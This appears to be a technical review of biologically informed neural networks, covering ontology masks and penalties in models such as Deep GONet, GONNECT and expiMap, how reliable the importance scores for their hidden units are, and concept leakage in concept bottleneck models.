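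Da Costa Avelar and colleagues applied the method to breast cancer, using six kinds of molecular data. Gene activity, proteins and microRNAs (short molecules that regulate genes) contributed most to predicting survival and cancer type. The researchers also trained 2,560 models to measure how closely the scores agree between runs. Dropout, which randomly switches off some pathway scores during training, improved agreement, but too much of it could reduce predictive performance.

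### An ontology of clinical concepts

The approach also works with ordinary patient records. *Utilizing Concept Ontologies for Designing Neural Network-Based Classifiers* (Szwed, Bazan and colleagues, 2026) presents CANON, a classifier for tables of clinical data. Such tables mix very different kinds of measurement, and methods that combine many decision trees often outperform neural networks on them.

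CANON groups the features under a predefined hierarchy of concepts. It combines this hierarchy with a mixture of experts, in which several small networks specialise and the model weights their outputs. It also uses attention, which computes for each case how much one part of the model should draw on another. The ontology therefore organises the features into modules, whereas P-NET's ontology determines which individual weights may exist.

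Szwed and colleagues tested CANON on 848 patients with a form of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and on 200 patients examined for narrowed coronary arteries. The first group was described by 142 features and the second by 593. CANON had the highest average AUC in both groups, at 0.943 and 0.948. It beat three other neural networks and a simple probabilistic classifier in all eight rounds of testing on each group.

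The advantage over tree-based methods was less certain. On the coronary data, CANON's AUC was 0.124 higher than that of random forests. The other three comparisons with tree-based methods, including XGBoost, showed no statistically significant difference. Each round on the coronary data tested only 25 patients, so moderate differences would have been hard to detect.

Szwed and colleagues also removed parts of CANON to measure what each contributed. Organising the features into concepts improved predictions on the coronary data, which had almost three features per patient. This agrees with P-NET's larger lead over dense networks in small samples. The component that combines information between concepts in a fixed direction did not improve predictions, and the researchers kept it only to make the model easier to interpret.

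## Penalising links outside the ontology instead of removing them

A mask sets to zero every link missing from the ontology, whether the link is biologically impossible or just undiscovered. A designer can instead keep all the links and penalise the use of those outside the ontology. The stronger the penalty, the less the data can add to the recorded knowledge.

### How a preference becomes a prohibition

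A model with two inputs shows what happens as such a penalty grows. Let C be a known cause of the outcome and U an unknown one, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.6. The outcome is Y = C + U, so each input has a true weight of 1. The model predicts aC + bU, and training minimises

average of (Y − aC − bU)² + k b²

The penalty, of strength k, applies only to U. If U has a weight of b, a part of the outcome equal to (1 − b)U remains unexplained. C can replace some of it, because the best guess of U from C alone is 0.6C. The best weight on C is therefore

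a = 1 + 0.6(1 − b)

The part of U that C cannot predict has a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, which leaves an error of 0.64(1 − b)². Minimising 0.64(1 − b)² + k b² gives

b = 0.64 / (0.64 + k)

| Penalty strength k | Weight on U | Weight on C | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.16 |
| Infinite | 0 | 1.6 | 0.64 |

An infinite penalty gives the same model as deleting U. If only C can be measured, 1.6 is the best weight on C for predicting Y. As an explanation, that weight overstates the effect of C, the known cause, by 60%, because a treatment that lowered C by one unit and left U unchanged would lower Y by only 1.

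Deleting U distorts the explanation most when it reduces accuracy least, so the distortion is hard to detect from accuracy alone. With a correlation of ρ between the causes, the deletion raises the weight on C to 1 + ρ and lowers the explained share of the outcome's variance by (1 − ρ)/2. That loss is 20% at ρ = 0.6 but only 5% at ρ = 0.9, where the weight on C is 1.9. For models trained at ρ = 0.6, if C and U later became uncorrelated, the error of the model without U would rise from 0.64 to 1.36, while the model with k = 0.64 would have an error of 0.34.

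The same thing can happen in an ontology-shaped network, where annotated genes can stand in for a correlated gene that has no annotation.

With a penalty of k|b| instead of k b², b equals 1 − k/1.28, so U drops out completely once k reaches 1.28.

### Deep GONet

Victoria Bourgeais and colleagues applied a squared penalty to the Gene Ontology in *Deep GONet* (2021), a network that detects cancer from gene activity. Its six hidden layers have one unit for every biological process on levels 7 to 2 of the ontology, from specific to general. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and training minimises

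cross-entropy + α Σ ‖W * (1 − C)‖₂²

The sum runs over the layers, and W holds a layer's weights. C, which earlier stood for the known cause, is now a matrix with a 1 for each link in the ontology and a 0 for every other link. The penalty therefore adds up the squares of the weights outside the ontology. It does not apply to ontology links or to links from the last hidden layer to the output.

The designers kept links outside the ontology because the ontology is incomplete. Their data came from gene chips, which measure gene activity with 54,675 probes, short pieces of DNA that each target a region of one or more genes. A mask would have disconnected the 33% of probes that had no annotation. They add that some recorded links may be wrong, though training can shrink the weights of those links even in a masked network.

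This flexibility requires a very large network. Deep GONet has about 90 million links, and about 48,000 of them (0.05%) are in the ontology. About 90% of these ontology links run from the probes to the first hidden layer. The five layers above it receive fewer than 5,000 in total, so each unit there has one or two incoming ontology links on average.

### Accuracy as the penalty grows

Bourgeais and colleagues trained the network on samples from 17 tissue types, two thirds of them cancerous, and repeated the training ten times at each penalty strength. They also compared the average absolute weight of the ontology links with that of the other links.

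| α | Accuracy | Average ontology weight ÷ average other weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.945 | Close to 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.945 | Below 10 |
| 0.01 | About 0.92 | About 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 in some runs, about 0.9 in others | Between 1,000 and 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.66 | About 10,000 |

The ratio shows that the penalty shifts weight towards the ontology, while ordinary ridge and lasso penalties left the ratio at 1 whatever their strength. But a ratio of averages can make the result look better than it is, because the network has more than 1,800 other links for each ontology link. Even if the average ontology link is 1,000 times as heavy as the average link outside, the absolute weights outside the ontology add up to nearly twice those inside it. The ratio therefore cannot rule out that most of the prediction bypasses the ontology, although this need not happen, because many tiny weights with opposite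 signs largely cancel.

The penalty also doesn't force the network to use the ontology's links. At α = 0.01, the weakest ontology link in the first layer had a weight of about 0.000007, and about 33 million links in that layer were stronger.

### Did the ontology fail, or the training?

A model that labels every sample as cancer gets an accuracy of 0.66. *Deep GONet* concludes from the collapse at high α that accurate predictions need some links outside the ontology. That may be wrong, because an infinite penalty should turn Deep GONet into a masked network, which still has 48,000 unpenalised links to learn from. Similarly, in the example with two inputs, the model still predicts from C under an infinite penalty.

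The runs at α = 0.1 are the best evidence that the problem was in training. They used the same data, links and objective, and differed only in their random starting weights. Some reached an accuracy of about 0.9, so a good solution existed at that strength, and the other runs failed to find it.

The network's starting weights could explain such failures. Deep GONet uses He initialisation, which gives a unit with n inputs a typical starting weight of √(2/n), so that signals keep roughly the same size as they pass through a fully connected network. A unit in the second hidden layer has 1,574 inputs, so its starting weights are around 0.036. If a strong penalty quickly removes everything except the ontology's links, that unit has about 1.2 inputs left on average and passes on roughly 4% of the signal. The next four layers weaken it in the same way, by a factor of about a million in all. The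 corrections passed back through the network during training would shrink as well, so the weights on the ontology's links might never grow. One could test this explanation by basing the starting weights on the number of ontology links instead, or by raising α gradually during training.

Networks with only ontology links can learn, as P-NET did. Lieftinck (2025), in *From Latent to Blatant Space*, adds evidence from GONNECT, a family of autoencoders built on the Gene Ontology. When the encoder, the half that compresses the input, had only ontology links, the model reconstructed gene activity about as well as a fully connected one with some 300 times as many weights. However, the model had the help of an ordinary decoder, and the data contained only annotated genes. Training was also harder. Each pass through the data took an average of 7.2 seconds for the GONNECT models and 1.1 seconds for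 the fully connected network, and when both halves followed the ontology, training needed 17 times as many passes. Lieftinck attributes the difficulty partly to the placeholder units that carry signals across skipped levels, because resetting their weights after each step disrupts training.

The closest comparison is *GraphGONet* (2022), by Bourgeais, Zehraoui and Hanczar, who also developed Deep GONet. It builds the ontology's graph into the hidden layers and reports accuracy on a par with the best models that offer no explanation. Its released code uses the same collection of gene-chip samples but only 36,834 inputs, or 67% of the probes, which matches the share with annotations. If those inputs are the annotated probes, good accuracy does not require the unannotated ones.

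However, the two designs also differ in where gene activity enters the network. Every unit in GraphGONet combines gene activity with information from neighbouring units, whereas genes enter Deep GONet only at level 7, so a probe annotated only to more general terms has no ontology link into Deep GONet. The ontology as a whole may therefore contain enough information even if the six levels in Deep GONet do not. Training failure is the more likely cause of the collapse, but nobody has shown how accurate a well-trained masked version of Deep GONet would be.

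### What the chosen penalty costs

Bourgeais and colleagues chose α = 0.01 for the gene-chip data. They also tested the design on 11 types of cancer and some normal tissue from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. The plain network in the table has three hidden layers and no ontology.

| Model | Gene chips: accuracy | Gene chips: AUC | Cancer Genome Atlas: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep GONet | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.970 |
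| Plain network | 0.951 | 0.986 | 0.962 |
| Support vector machine | 0.948 | 0.944 | 0.977 |
| XGBoost | 0.936 | 0.930 | 0.974 |
| Random forest | 0.904 | 0.895 | 0.968 |

Deep GONet did substantially worse than the plain network on the gene chips, although the paper describes the results as similar. On the 4,462 test samples, Deep GONet made about 335 mistakes and the plain network about 219. The difference in AUC is even larger. On the second dataset, Deep GONet classified only about ten more samples correctly than the plain network, out of nearly 1,300, and the support vector machine beat both.

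Concept credible models, a similar mixed design, are trained under a stricter rule, with the strongest penalty that causes no detectable loss of accuracy. With 4,462 test samples, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 0.945 extends about 0.7 percentage points either way. The fall to 0.92 is well outside that interval, so this rule would have required a weaker penalty and allowed heavier use of links outside the ontology.

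### Whether units answer to their own genes

In Deep GONet, unlike in a masked network, any probe can influence any of the 1,574 units in the first hidden layer, so its developers checked what drives these units.

For each of the 1,574 terms, they set all inputs to zero except the probes annotated to that term, ran the test samples through the network and recorded the average output of every unit. A unit passes if the probes of its own term activate it more than those of any other term.

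By this standard, 850 units passed. Another 121 responded to their own probes, but those probes ranked between 2nd and 16th. The remaining 603 did not respond to their own probes. Of these, 591 responded to no term's probes, and most of them contributed little to the predictions, so an explanation would seldom mention them. The other 12 responded to some other term's probes, and all 12 were among the 1,000 units that contributed most.

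These figures suggest that the penalty mostly worked, but they show only which probes drive a unit, not whether the unit measures the process it is named after.

In one failure, a unit named after the negative regulation of CCL4, a signalling protein of the immune system, ranked 15th in importance in its layer. The two probes annotated to its term, with weights of 0.1 and 0.04, did not activate it. Of the 1,000 strongest input links outside the ontology, 890 led to this unit, and most of the strong links outside the ontology came from probes with no annotation. Training had evidently made the unit carry signals from the unannotated probes, but its label stayed the same, so a doctor who read the explanation would conclude that CCL4 regulation mattered.

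The squared penalty makes such a takeover easier because it shrinks when a weight is spread over many links. A weight of 1 on a single link adds a penalty of 1² = 1. If 100 probes measure the same thing, a weight of 0.01 on each has the same effect but adds only 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. In the two-input example, splitting U into 100 identical copies would divide the effective penalty by 100. At k = 0.64, the combined weight on U would then be 0.99 instead of 0.5. Genes that work together often rise and fall together, so a chip with 54,675 probes offers many chances to spread a signal this way.

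Deep GONet's formula has a second loophole. It doesn't penalise the ontology links leading out of a unit, so a unit can collect a weak signal through lightly penalised outside links with small weights and pass it on through an ontology link with a large weight. This could explain why the outside links gathered on a single unit, since one such unit may be enough.

### Soft links with an absolute-value penalty

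GONNECT-SL, the soft version of Lieftinck's network, closes the loophole for spread-out signals by penalising absolute values:

reconstruction error + α × average absolute weight outside the ontology

One link with a weight of 1 now adds as much to the penalty as 100 links with weights of 0.01. The penalty is averaged over roughly 3.5 million links instead of summed, so its α of 1,000 amounts to about 0.0003 per unit of weight. The values of α in GONNECT-SL and Deep GONet are therefore not comparable.

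Lieftinck trained the models on 9,797 tumour samples of 32 cancer types, using the 1,000 annotated genes whose activity varied most. He chose α so that the models used as few links outside the ontology as possible while matching the performance of a fully connected network. Only 174 of the links outside the ontology, or 0.005%, ended up with an absolute weight above 0.01, and 96% stayed below 0.001.

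The soft links improved reconstruction in both halves of the autoencoder, but much more in the decoder, which has to rebuild the activity of every gene from a small number of general terms. With only ontology links, the decoder had performed significantly worse than the encoder, and the soft links closed this gap.

Some of the new links made biological sense. The ten strongest links from genes to terms all led to ERAD, a process by which cells dispose of misfolded proteins. Three of the genes have known roles in the cell's response to stress or misfolded proteins. Others have more to do with cholesterol transport or insulin sensitivity and probably shouldn't be linked to ERAD.

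The network also linked two terms, tissue development and the promotion of a change in which surface cells become mobile. Biologists already accept this link, but Lieftinck had removed it while simplifying the ontology, and training recovered it. This is better evidence than a literature search after the fact, because a persistent search can turn up a paper to support many pairs of biological terms. But it is one link among 174. A stronger test would hide many known links before training and count how many the network recovered.

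ERAD also resembles the unit that Deep GONet's unannotated probes took over, in that ERAD had only one annotated gene in the dataset and the Deep GONet term had two probes. In both the encoder and the decoder of GONNECT-SL, a single unit was part of more than half of the ten strongest soft links between genes and terms. The encoder's unit started with one incoming link and the decoder's with four. Lieftinck asks whether these hubs reflect biology or the way such networks learn. A similar hub appeared in Deep GONet, which has a different penalty and a different task, and this suggests that they come from the way the networks learn. A unit with few genes of its own carries little information, so training can use it for something else with little effect on the prediction. New links into a poorly studied term may therefore reveal little about that term's biology, although biologists would most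 like suggestions for these terms.

The training data may also have influenced which links formed. Most of the active soft links involved cancer-related processes, and the network was trained only on tumours. Training on healthy tissue would show whether the same links appear.

### Soft gene sets in single-cell models

Biologists often use autoencoders to summarise measurements of gene activity in individual cells. *VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity* (Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues, 2021) ties the units of such a model to gene sets. VEGA's encoder is an ordinary deep network that produces one score for each set. Its decoder is linear and masked so that each score helps reconstruct only the genes in its set. The researchers also tried masking the encoder, or both halves. All three masked versions performed slightly worse than an unmasked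 model, and the researchers chose the masked decoder because it best separated known cell types and states.

Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues (2023), in *Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases*, present expiMap, which has a similar design but offers a soft alternative to the mask. For every gene g outside set j, the decoder weight w_gj adds to a penalty:

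γ Σ |w_gj|

A gene outside the set can join it if this improves the reconstruction enough. Because the decoder has a single linear layer, a reader can see which genes have joined. In Deep GONet, a signal from outside the ontology can enter at any of six layers and mix with other signals in later layers.

Lotfollahi and colleagues tested whether the model could make up for missing gene sets. They trained it on healthy blood cells without any B cells, which make antibodies. They also left out the two gene sets most specific to B cells and the gene sets for the response to interferon, a signalling protein that cells release during viral infections. They then added data that included B cells and cells treated with interferon, and gave the model four new units. One had a soft tie to a B-cell gene set, and the other three had no gene set.

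The B-cell unit finished with 84 active genes, 66 from its set and 18 from outside. A separate statistical test identified nine of those 18 as B-cell markers. Without that test, the researchers could not have told useful additions from genes that happened to vary with the others.

This softness is optional. *Supervised discovery of interpretable gene programs from single-cell data*, which compares expiMap with a rival method, reports that expiMap cannot add genes to its sets under the default settings, and that most of the demonstrations in the original paper used those settings. The evidence that expiMap works well therefore mostly concerns hard gene sets. To use the soft version on immune cell data, the researchers raised the penalty from 0.5 in steps of 0.1 until more than 95% of the genes were inactive, at 0.8. They used 0.4 for another task, recovering genes that they had deliberately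 left out of the sets. A rule based on the share of inactive genes keeps the sets short, but it does not account for how many genes the experts missed.

### Units without a gene set

The other three new units in expiMap's test had no prior knowledge attached. One learned to separate myeloid cells, a family that includes monocytes, from the rest. Another captured the response to interferon, although the researchers had removed the gene sets that describe it. The third stayed inactive for most of training and then began to detect dendritic cells, which alert other immune cells to infections.

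Free units can represent knowledge missing from the ontology. In Deep GONet, signals from unannotated probes had to pass through units that already had names. A free unit can carry these signals without misleading readers, because it has no name until someone investigates it. Bourgeais and colleagues plan to add free units to Deep GONet for genes without annotations.

A free unit could also duplicate a named one and draw credit away from it. ExpiMap discourages this with a penalty on statistical dependence between each free unit and all the other units. Another penalty, on the absolute values of the free unit's weights, keeps its list of genes short and can switch off a unit that isn't needed to fit the data. The new myeloid unit was mostly new. No single Reactome gene set contained more than 24% of its 50 most influential genes, and the only significant overlap was with a very general set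 of 491 immune genes.

It is hard to find out what a free unit means. Lotfollahi and colleagues identified theirs by checking which cells had high scores and which genes had large weights. This was fairly easy because they knew what they had removed. They acknowledge that for an unfamiliar disease, checking the genes in a new unit would take further expert knowledge. A free unit could just as well have learned a difference between laboratories, and a short list of genes alone would not show this.

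### Pruning the ontology

The designs so far add to the recorded knowledge. Designers can also remove parts that the data do not need, and expiMap does this with a penalty on whole gene sets:

α Σ ‖w_j‖₂

Here w_j contains all the decoder weights of gene set j, and ‖w_j‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Statisticians call this penalty a group lasso because it can make all of a gene set's weights zero together.

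Suppose an ordinary training step leaves a gene set with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 on its two member genes and 0.02 on an outside gene. The computer then applies both penalties.

1. It moves the outside gene's weight towards zero by a fixed amount, say 0.05. The weight is smaller than that, so it becomes zero and the gene leaves the set.
2. It calculates the size of the whole set, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
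3. It reduces this size by another fixed amount, say 0.1, and scales the weights to match. They become 0.24 and 0.32.

If the size in the second step had been below 0.1, both weights would have become zero, switching off the gene set. A gene set stays active only if each training step restores what the penalty takes away from its weights, which happens only when doing so improves the reconstruction.

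A process can be active even when the model leaves its gene set inactive. Many sets in Reactome share genes, and the model may drop one of two overlapping sets as redundant. Which one it keeps can depend on small differences in the data, as when lasso chooses between correlated features. Removing gene sets by hand before training is riskier. When Lotfollahi and colleagues deleted the five sets that best distinguished interferon-treated cells from untreated ones and retrained the model, it no longer separated the two kinds of cell properly.

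A designer can also train with a soft penalty first and then remove the links that remain weak after fitting the data. In the two-input example, if the designer trains without a penalty and then deletes U, C keeps its weight of 1 and the error is 1.00. Training with k = 0.64 first raises the weight on C to 1.3, so the same deletion leaves an error of 0.73. Retraining after the deletion brings the weight to 1.6 and the error to 0.64, with or without the earlier penalty. The penalty reduces the error caused by the deletion, and retraining reduces it as far as possible, but retraining also makes the network overstate C more. A pruned network that has recovered most of its accuracy may therefore give a less truthful explanation than it did before pruning.

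## Whether a named unit and its importance score can be trusted

To draw biological conclusions from an ontology-shaped network, researchers usually compute an importance score for every hidden unit, rank the units in each layer, and report the top terms as processes that matter for the outcome. For example, if the unit named after DNA repair ranks first in a network that predicts metastasis, they conclude that DNA repair plays a part in metastasis.

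But a unit can also score highly because of the network's random initial weights, because it has many connections, or because it carries information unrelated to its name. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) reviewed 25 such models and found that only one team had trained its model repeatedly to see whether the scores changed, and only one other had compared its scores with those of networks trained on shuffled labels.

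### Scores that depend on the starting weights

*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (Fortelny and Bock, 2020) studies these problems in networks whose units represent genes and proteins and whose connections represent known regulatory relationships. Its main example is a network that predicts whether a T cell, a type of immune cell, has received a signal through its receptor. The network takes the activities of the cell's genes as inputs and passes them through units for transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off) and signalling proteins to a unit for the receptor.

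To score a unit, they raise and lower its value h slightly and measure how much the predicted probability p changes:

score = |p(h + 0.001) − p(h − 0.001)| / 0.002

The score is an absolute value because the sign of a hidden unit's value is arbitrary. Like an input gradient, it can be near zero when the prediction has levelled off, even if the network depends on that unit.

Fortelny and Bock simulated a network in which two hidden units received equally informative genes. Across repeated training runs, the two units' scores had a correlation of −0.79, so when one was high the other tended to be low. This is the same problem as choosing between body mass index and waist circumference, but inside the network. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, the correlation rose to 0.99 because predictions could no longer depend on only one of the units. In the T-cell network,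 10% dropout raised the median correlation between runs from 0.74 to 0.91 and lowered the median AUC only from 0.984 to 0.982.

Dropout makes the scores more stable by dividing credit between the two proteins, much as ridge regression does between correlated features, but it cannot show which protein the cell uses. Heavy dropout can also make scores stable by making different pathways more alike. In the pathway autoencoder of da Costa Avelar and colleagues, both agreement between runs and similarity between pathways rose when dropout increased from 70% to 80%, the former sharply. At high dropout, the pathways most informative about breast cancer type varied more between runs.

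Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET, the prostate cancer network, 50 times from new random weights. All the retrained networks predicted about as well as the published one. Many units kept similar importance scores, but a considerable number did not. In the fifth and sixth layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. Scores varied more in DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, where correlations between runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98.

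The attribution method also makes some difference. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (2025) measured how much the importance of each genetic variant changed across ten retrained networks. The typical variation was 38% of a variant's average importance for simple gradients and about 45% for DeepLIFT, the method used to interpret P-NET. Esser-Skala and Fortelny recommend averaging the scores over many runs, which reduces this kind of variation.

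### Why a well-connected unit scores highly

Averaging over runs does not remove a bias that is the same in every run. Suppose a network has a narrow term with two genes and a broad term with eight. Each term's unit sums its genes' values, and training adjusts only the two weights from the units to the output, starting from zero. Every gene predicts the outcome perfectly, with a value of 1 in one class and −1 in the other.

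The narrow unit's value is then 2 or −2, and the broad unit's is 8 or −8. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its unit, so the broad unit's weight grows four times as fast. The broad unit's value is also four times as large, so it contributes 16 times as much to the prediction, or 94% of the total against the narrow unit's 6%. All ten genes are equally informative, so this difference comes entirely from how the genes are wired to the units.

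Broad terms also have more opportunities to fit noise. Suppose a study has 41 patients, and a researcher fits a separate linear regression to the genes of each term. The term's score is the share of the variation in the outcome that its genes explain in these patients. Genes unrelated to the outcome still explain some of it by chance, and the average share is

number of genes / (number of patients − 1)

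This is 5% for two genes and 20% for eight. Suppose the narrow term truly explains 12% of the variation and the broad term none. Shuffling the outcomes among the patients removes any real relationship, so the remaining scores are due to chance. The corrected score is the score on the original outcomes minus the score on the shuffled ones.

| Term | True share | Average score, real outcomes | Average score, shuffled outcomes | Corrected score |
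|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 2 genes | 12% | 16% | 5% | 11% |
| Broad, 8 genes | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

The raw scores rank the irrelevant term first, and the subtraction reverses the order. However, these scores are averages over many possible groups of patients. The broad term's chance score varies between groups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so in any one group its corrected score could easily come close to the narrow term's 11%. Retraining would not help, because every run would use the same 41 patients. A researcher could instead shuffle the outcomes many times and count how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

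The same caution applies to significance tests that treat each retrained network as a separate observation. Fortelny and Bock compared 42 networks trained on real data with 42 trained on artificial data. Training more networks makes such a test more sensitive without adding any cells to the data.

### Controls for the wiring

Fortelny and Bock introduced a control that uses artificial inputs that all predict the label equally well, which Esser-Skala and Fortelny call deterministic inputs. In their study of P-NET, Esser-Skala and Fortelny added a control with shuffled labels, which isolates something different.

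| Control | What the researcher changes | What the differences in scores reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The random starting weights | How far the scores depend on the starting point |
| Deterministic inputs | Every gene now predicts the label perfectly | The effect of the wiring when prediction is easy |
| Shuffled labels | Patients receive random labels but keep their real gene data | The effect of the wiring and the gene data when there is nothing real to learn |

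For the deterministic inputs, the researchers gave every gene in the metastatic tumours a mutation and extra copies, and every gene in the primary tumours neither. P-NET then predicted almost perfectly. The units still had very different scores, and these differences were similar in every run. The top-ranked units scored far higher on real data than on these inputs, but many lower-ranked units did not.

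When trained on shuffled labels, P-NET predicted no better than guessing on test patients, yet its importance scores were again similar from run to run. These scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the real scores, compared with 0.25 for the scores from deterministic inputs. They therefore account for about 23% of the variation in the real scores, although the networks that produced them had learned nothing about metastasis. A stable ranking is not enough to show that a network has found the relevant biology.

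The bias remained even after P-NET's own correction for very well-connected units. Scores were more closely related to two measures that take the whole network into account, reachability and betweenness, than to direct connections. Reachability is the number of units and inputs from which a signal can reach a given unit, and betweenness is the number of shortest paths through the network that pass through that unit.

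Other researchers correct the scores with a formula. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) describes an adjustment based on the logarithm of the number of nodes in each unit's reachable part of the network. *Biochemically Constrained Multi‐Omics Integration Reveals Protein–Metabolite Dependencies Across Diseases* (2026) uses two corrections, one based on direct connections. Using a formula avoids training control networks, but it works only if the formula matches how the bias grows. In the example with 41 patients, the chance score is proportional to the number of genes, so dividing by a logarithm would correct too little.

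### What remained after the correction

To correct P-NET's scores, Esser-Skala and Fortelny first adjusted the real and shuffled-label scores to have the same overall distribution. They then averaged each unit's scores over the runs and subtracted:

corrected score = average real score − average shuffled-label score

AR, the gene for the male hormone receptor, kept a strongly positive score. The score for MDM4, which the laboratory experiments had linked to prostate cancer, also stayed positive. The score for TP53 became negative, although TP53 had been among P-NET's top genes.

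TP53's negative score means that it ranked no higher with real labels than we would expect from its position and data. TP53 could still be relevant to prostate cancer. Because the adjustment gives both sets of scores the same average, the corrected scores average zero, so some units would have negative scores even if every unit mattered.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny attribute TP53's high control score to the network's wiring. TP53 has the same number of inputs as every other gene unit in P-NET, but its links to many pathways could raise its score. So could frequent mutation, because shuffling the labels leaves the mutation data unchanged. *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (Miller, Roman and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the mutation explanation. In simulations where no gene was truly related to the outcome, P-NET tended to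 rank more frequently mutated genes higher.

The subtraction can also hide units that matter. In the T-cell network, the receptor and ZAP70, a protein that passes on the receptor's signal, are essential to the process that the network was predicting. They sit at the top of the network and received the highest possible scores with both real data and deterministic inputs, so the subtraction removed them from the list of important proteins.

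The corrected scores did highlight other known regulators of T cells, including the NF-κB complex and the protein MAPK14. The standard machine-learning methods that Fortelny and Bock tried had missed these. A protein can become active without any change in its gene's activity, so a method that ranks only genes can overlook it. This is the best argument for interpreting hidden units, even though they are harder to check than inputs.

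Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET to predict metastasis in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer separately, with 717 to 1,668 samples of each. The raw importance scores for different cancers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83, so they were more similar than they should have been if they reflected what is particular to each cancer. After the correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47.

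A good correction would lower the correlations, but subtracting one noisy set of scores from another would also lower them somewhat. Cancers also share some biology, so correct scores could still be correlated. The results are strong evidence that the raw scores were not specific to each cancer, but weaker evidence that the corrected scores are right.

### Tests by the designers of P-NET

Elmarakeby and colleagues warned in the original P-NET paper that the trained model depends heavily on its training settings and the quality of the pathway annotations. Members of the same group have since tested the importance scores more directly.

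In *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the 20 most important genes from different training runs. They scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of genes the lists share by the number that appear in either list. Two lists with ten genes in common would score 10/30, or 0.33, and identical lists would score 1. Random forests and support vector machines had the most stable lists. P-NET was more stable than a fully connected network but far less stable than those older methods, although it predicted slightly better.

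P-NET did better on its pathway units, which the older methods do not have. For each unit, Glettig and colleagues divided the average importance across runs by its standard deviation. Some of P-NET's pathways had much higher ratios than the units of a network with random connections. Glettig and colleagues take this as a sign that the connections represent relevant biology, but scores were also reproducible when the labels were shuffled, so wiring alone can produce stability.

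They also used P-NET to predict whether cancer cells had a mutation in TP53. The two highest-scoring genes were MDM2 and CDKN1A, both of which have close, well-known links to TP53. In the first pathway layer, the highest-scoring unit represented a response to DNA damage that depends on TP53's protein. The third-ranked unit represented the trafficking of AMPA receptors, which carry signals between nerve cells and have no obvious connection to TP53. This unit also passed the paper's significance test (P < 0.0001), so a consistently high score does not establish a unit's biological meaning.

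Miller and colleagues tested whether P-NET could find a signal they had planted. They divided real prostate cancer samples into two classes at random, then made mutations in one gene more common in one class. Whenever P-NET predicted better than chance, it ranked that gene first. This is good evidence for its gene scores, because the researchers knew the right answer. But the signal was in a single input gene, so the test does not show whether a pathway unit's score reflects the process the unit is named after.

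A low score is harder to interpret, because a network can miss a signal that it would detect if other signals were absent. In another simulation, some genes mattered only through their correlations with other genes. P-NET recovered about 80% of them when they were the only signal, but about 60% when other genes had a strong, simple effect on the outcome.

Importance scores also depend on which data the researchers include. When Miller and colleagues added inherited gene variants to the tumour data, BRCA2 rose from 388th to 78th in importance among 4,854 genes, although the predictions did not improve. Inherited BRCA2 mutations are known to contribute to metastasis, so the new rank was more plausible.

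### Testing connections and units by intervening

Researchers can also test what a network depends on by changing part of it. In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) added 100 random false connections to a model of signalling inside cells. With a strong enough ridge penalty, training shrank the false connections more than the documented ones. They also set individual weights to zero and found that removing larger weights generally changed the output more.

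They describe passing this test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting such a model. Random connections are probably among the easier errors to reject. A false connection between two proteins whose activities rise and fall together could improve the predictions and survive training. Changing a weight shows what the model depends on but doesn't establish what the cell does. To test a named unit causally, biologists could block the corresponding pathway in living cells, measure the cells' genes again, and check whether the unit's value changes as expected.

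Checks of this kind are still rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (2026) reviewed 59 studies that trained models on known outcomes, including many whose models were not ontology-shaped. Of these studies, 25 checked whether their results were biologically plausible, but only two examined the biology in outside data, and only one explicitly tested whether its explanations were stable, faithful or robust.

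### Concept leakage

The controls on P-NET test importance scores, but they don't test whether a unit's value matches the process it is named after. Concept bottleneck models allow this test because people label the concepts in the training examples. But even a unit trained to match these labels can carry other information about the outcome. Researchers call this leakage.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain this with a classifier for cats and dogs. Its only concepts are "fur" and "tail", and both animals have both, so the concepts should not help to tell them apart. But the network passes on a probability for each concept instead of a plain yes or no, and small differences between the probabilities can work as a code. With made-up numbers, the code could look like this:

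| Animal | Fur | Tail | 200 × (fur − tail) | Predicted chance of a cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.98 | 0.96 | 4 | 98% |
| Dog | 0.96 | 0.98 | −4 | 2% |

The last column is the logistic function of the column before it. Someone reading the concepts would learn that the animal has fur and a tail, but not why the model chose "cat".

Training both parts together favors this code, because lowering one concept's probability from 0.98 to 0.96 adds only about 0.02 to the concept loss, while the loss for the animal's label falls from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.02. Leakage can also happen when the concept part is trained first, because the second part can learn to use whatever extra information the probabilities contain. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that the obvious countermeasures do not fully prevent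 leakage.

Havasi and colleagues' main remedy is to pass only yes-or-no concepts to the second part of the model. That part learns from the true concept labels, so it cannot learn a code based on small differences in the concept probabilities. To make a prediction, the model draws 200 sets of yes-or-no values from those probabilities and averages the resulting predictions.

This change alone lowers accuracy somewhat, partly because the model predicts each concept separately and can therefore produce impossible combinations, such as an animal with both fur and scales. The second change is to predict the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction takes the earlier ones into account.

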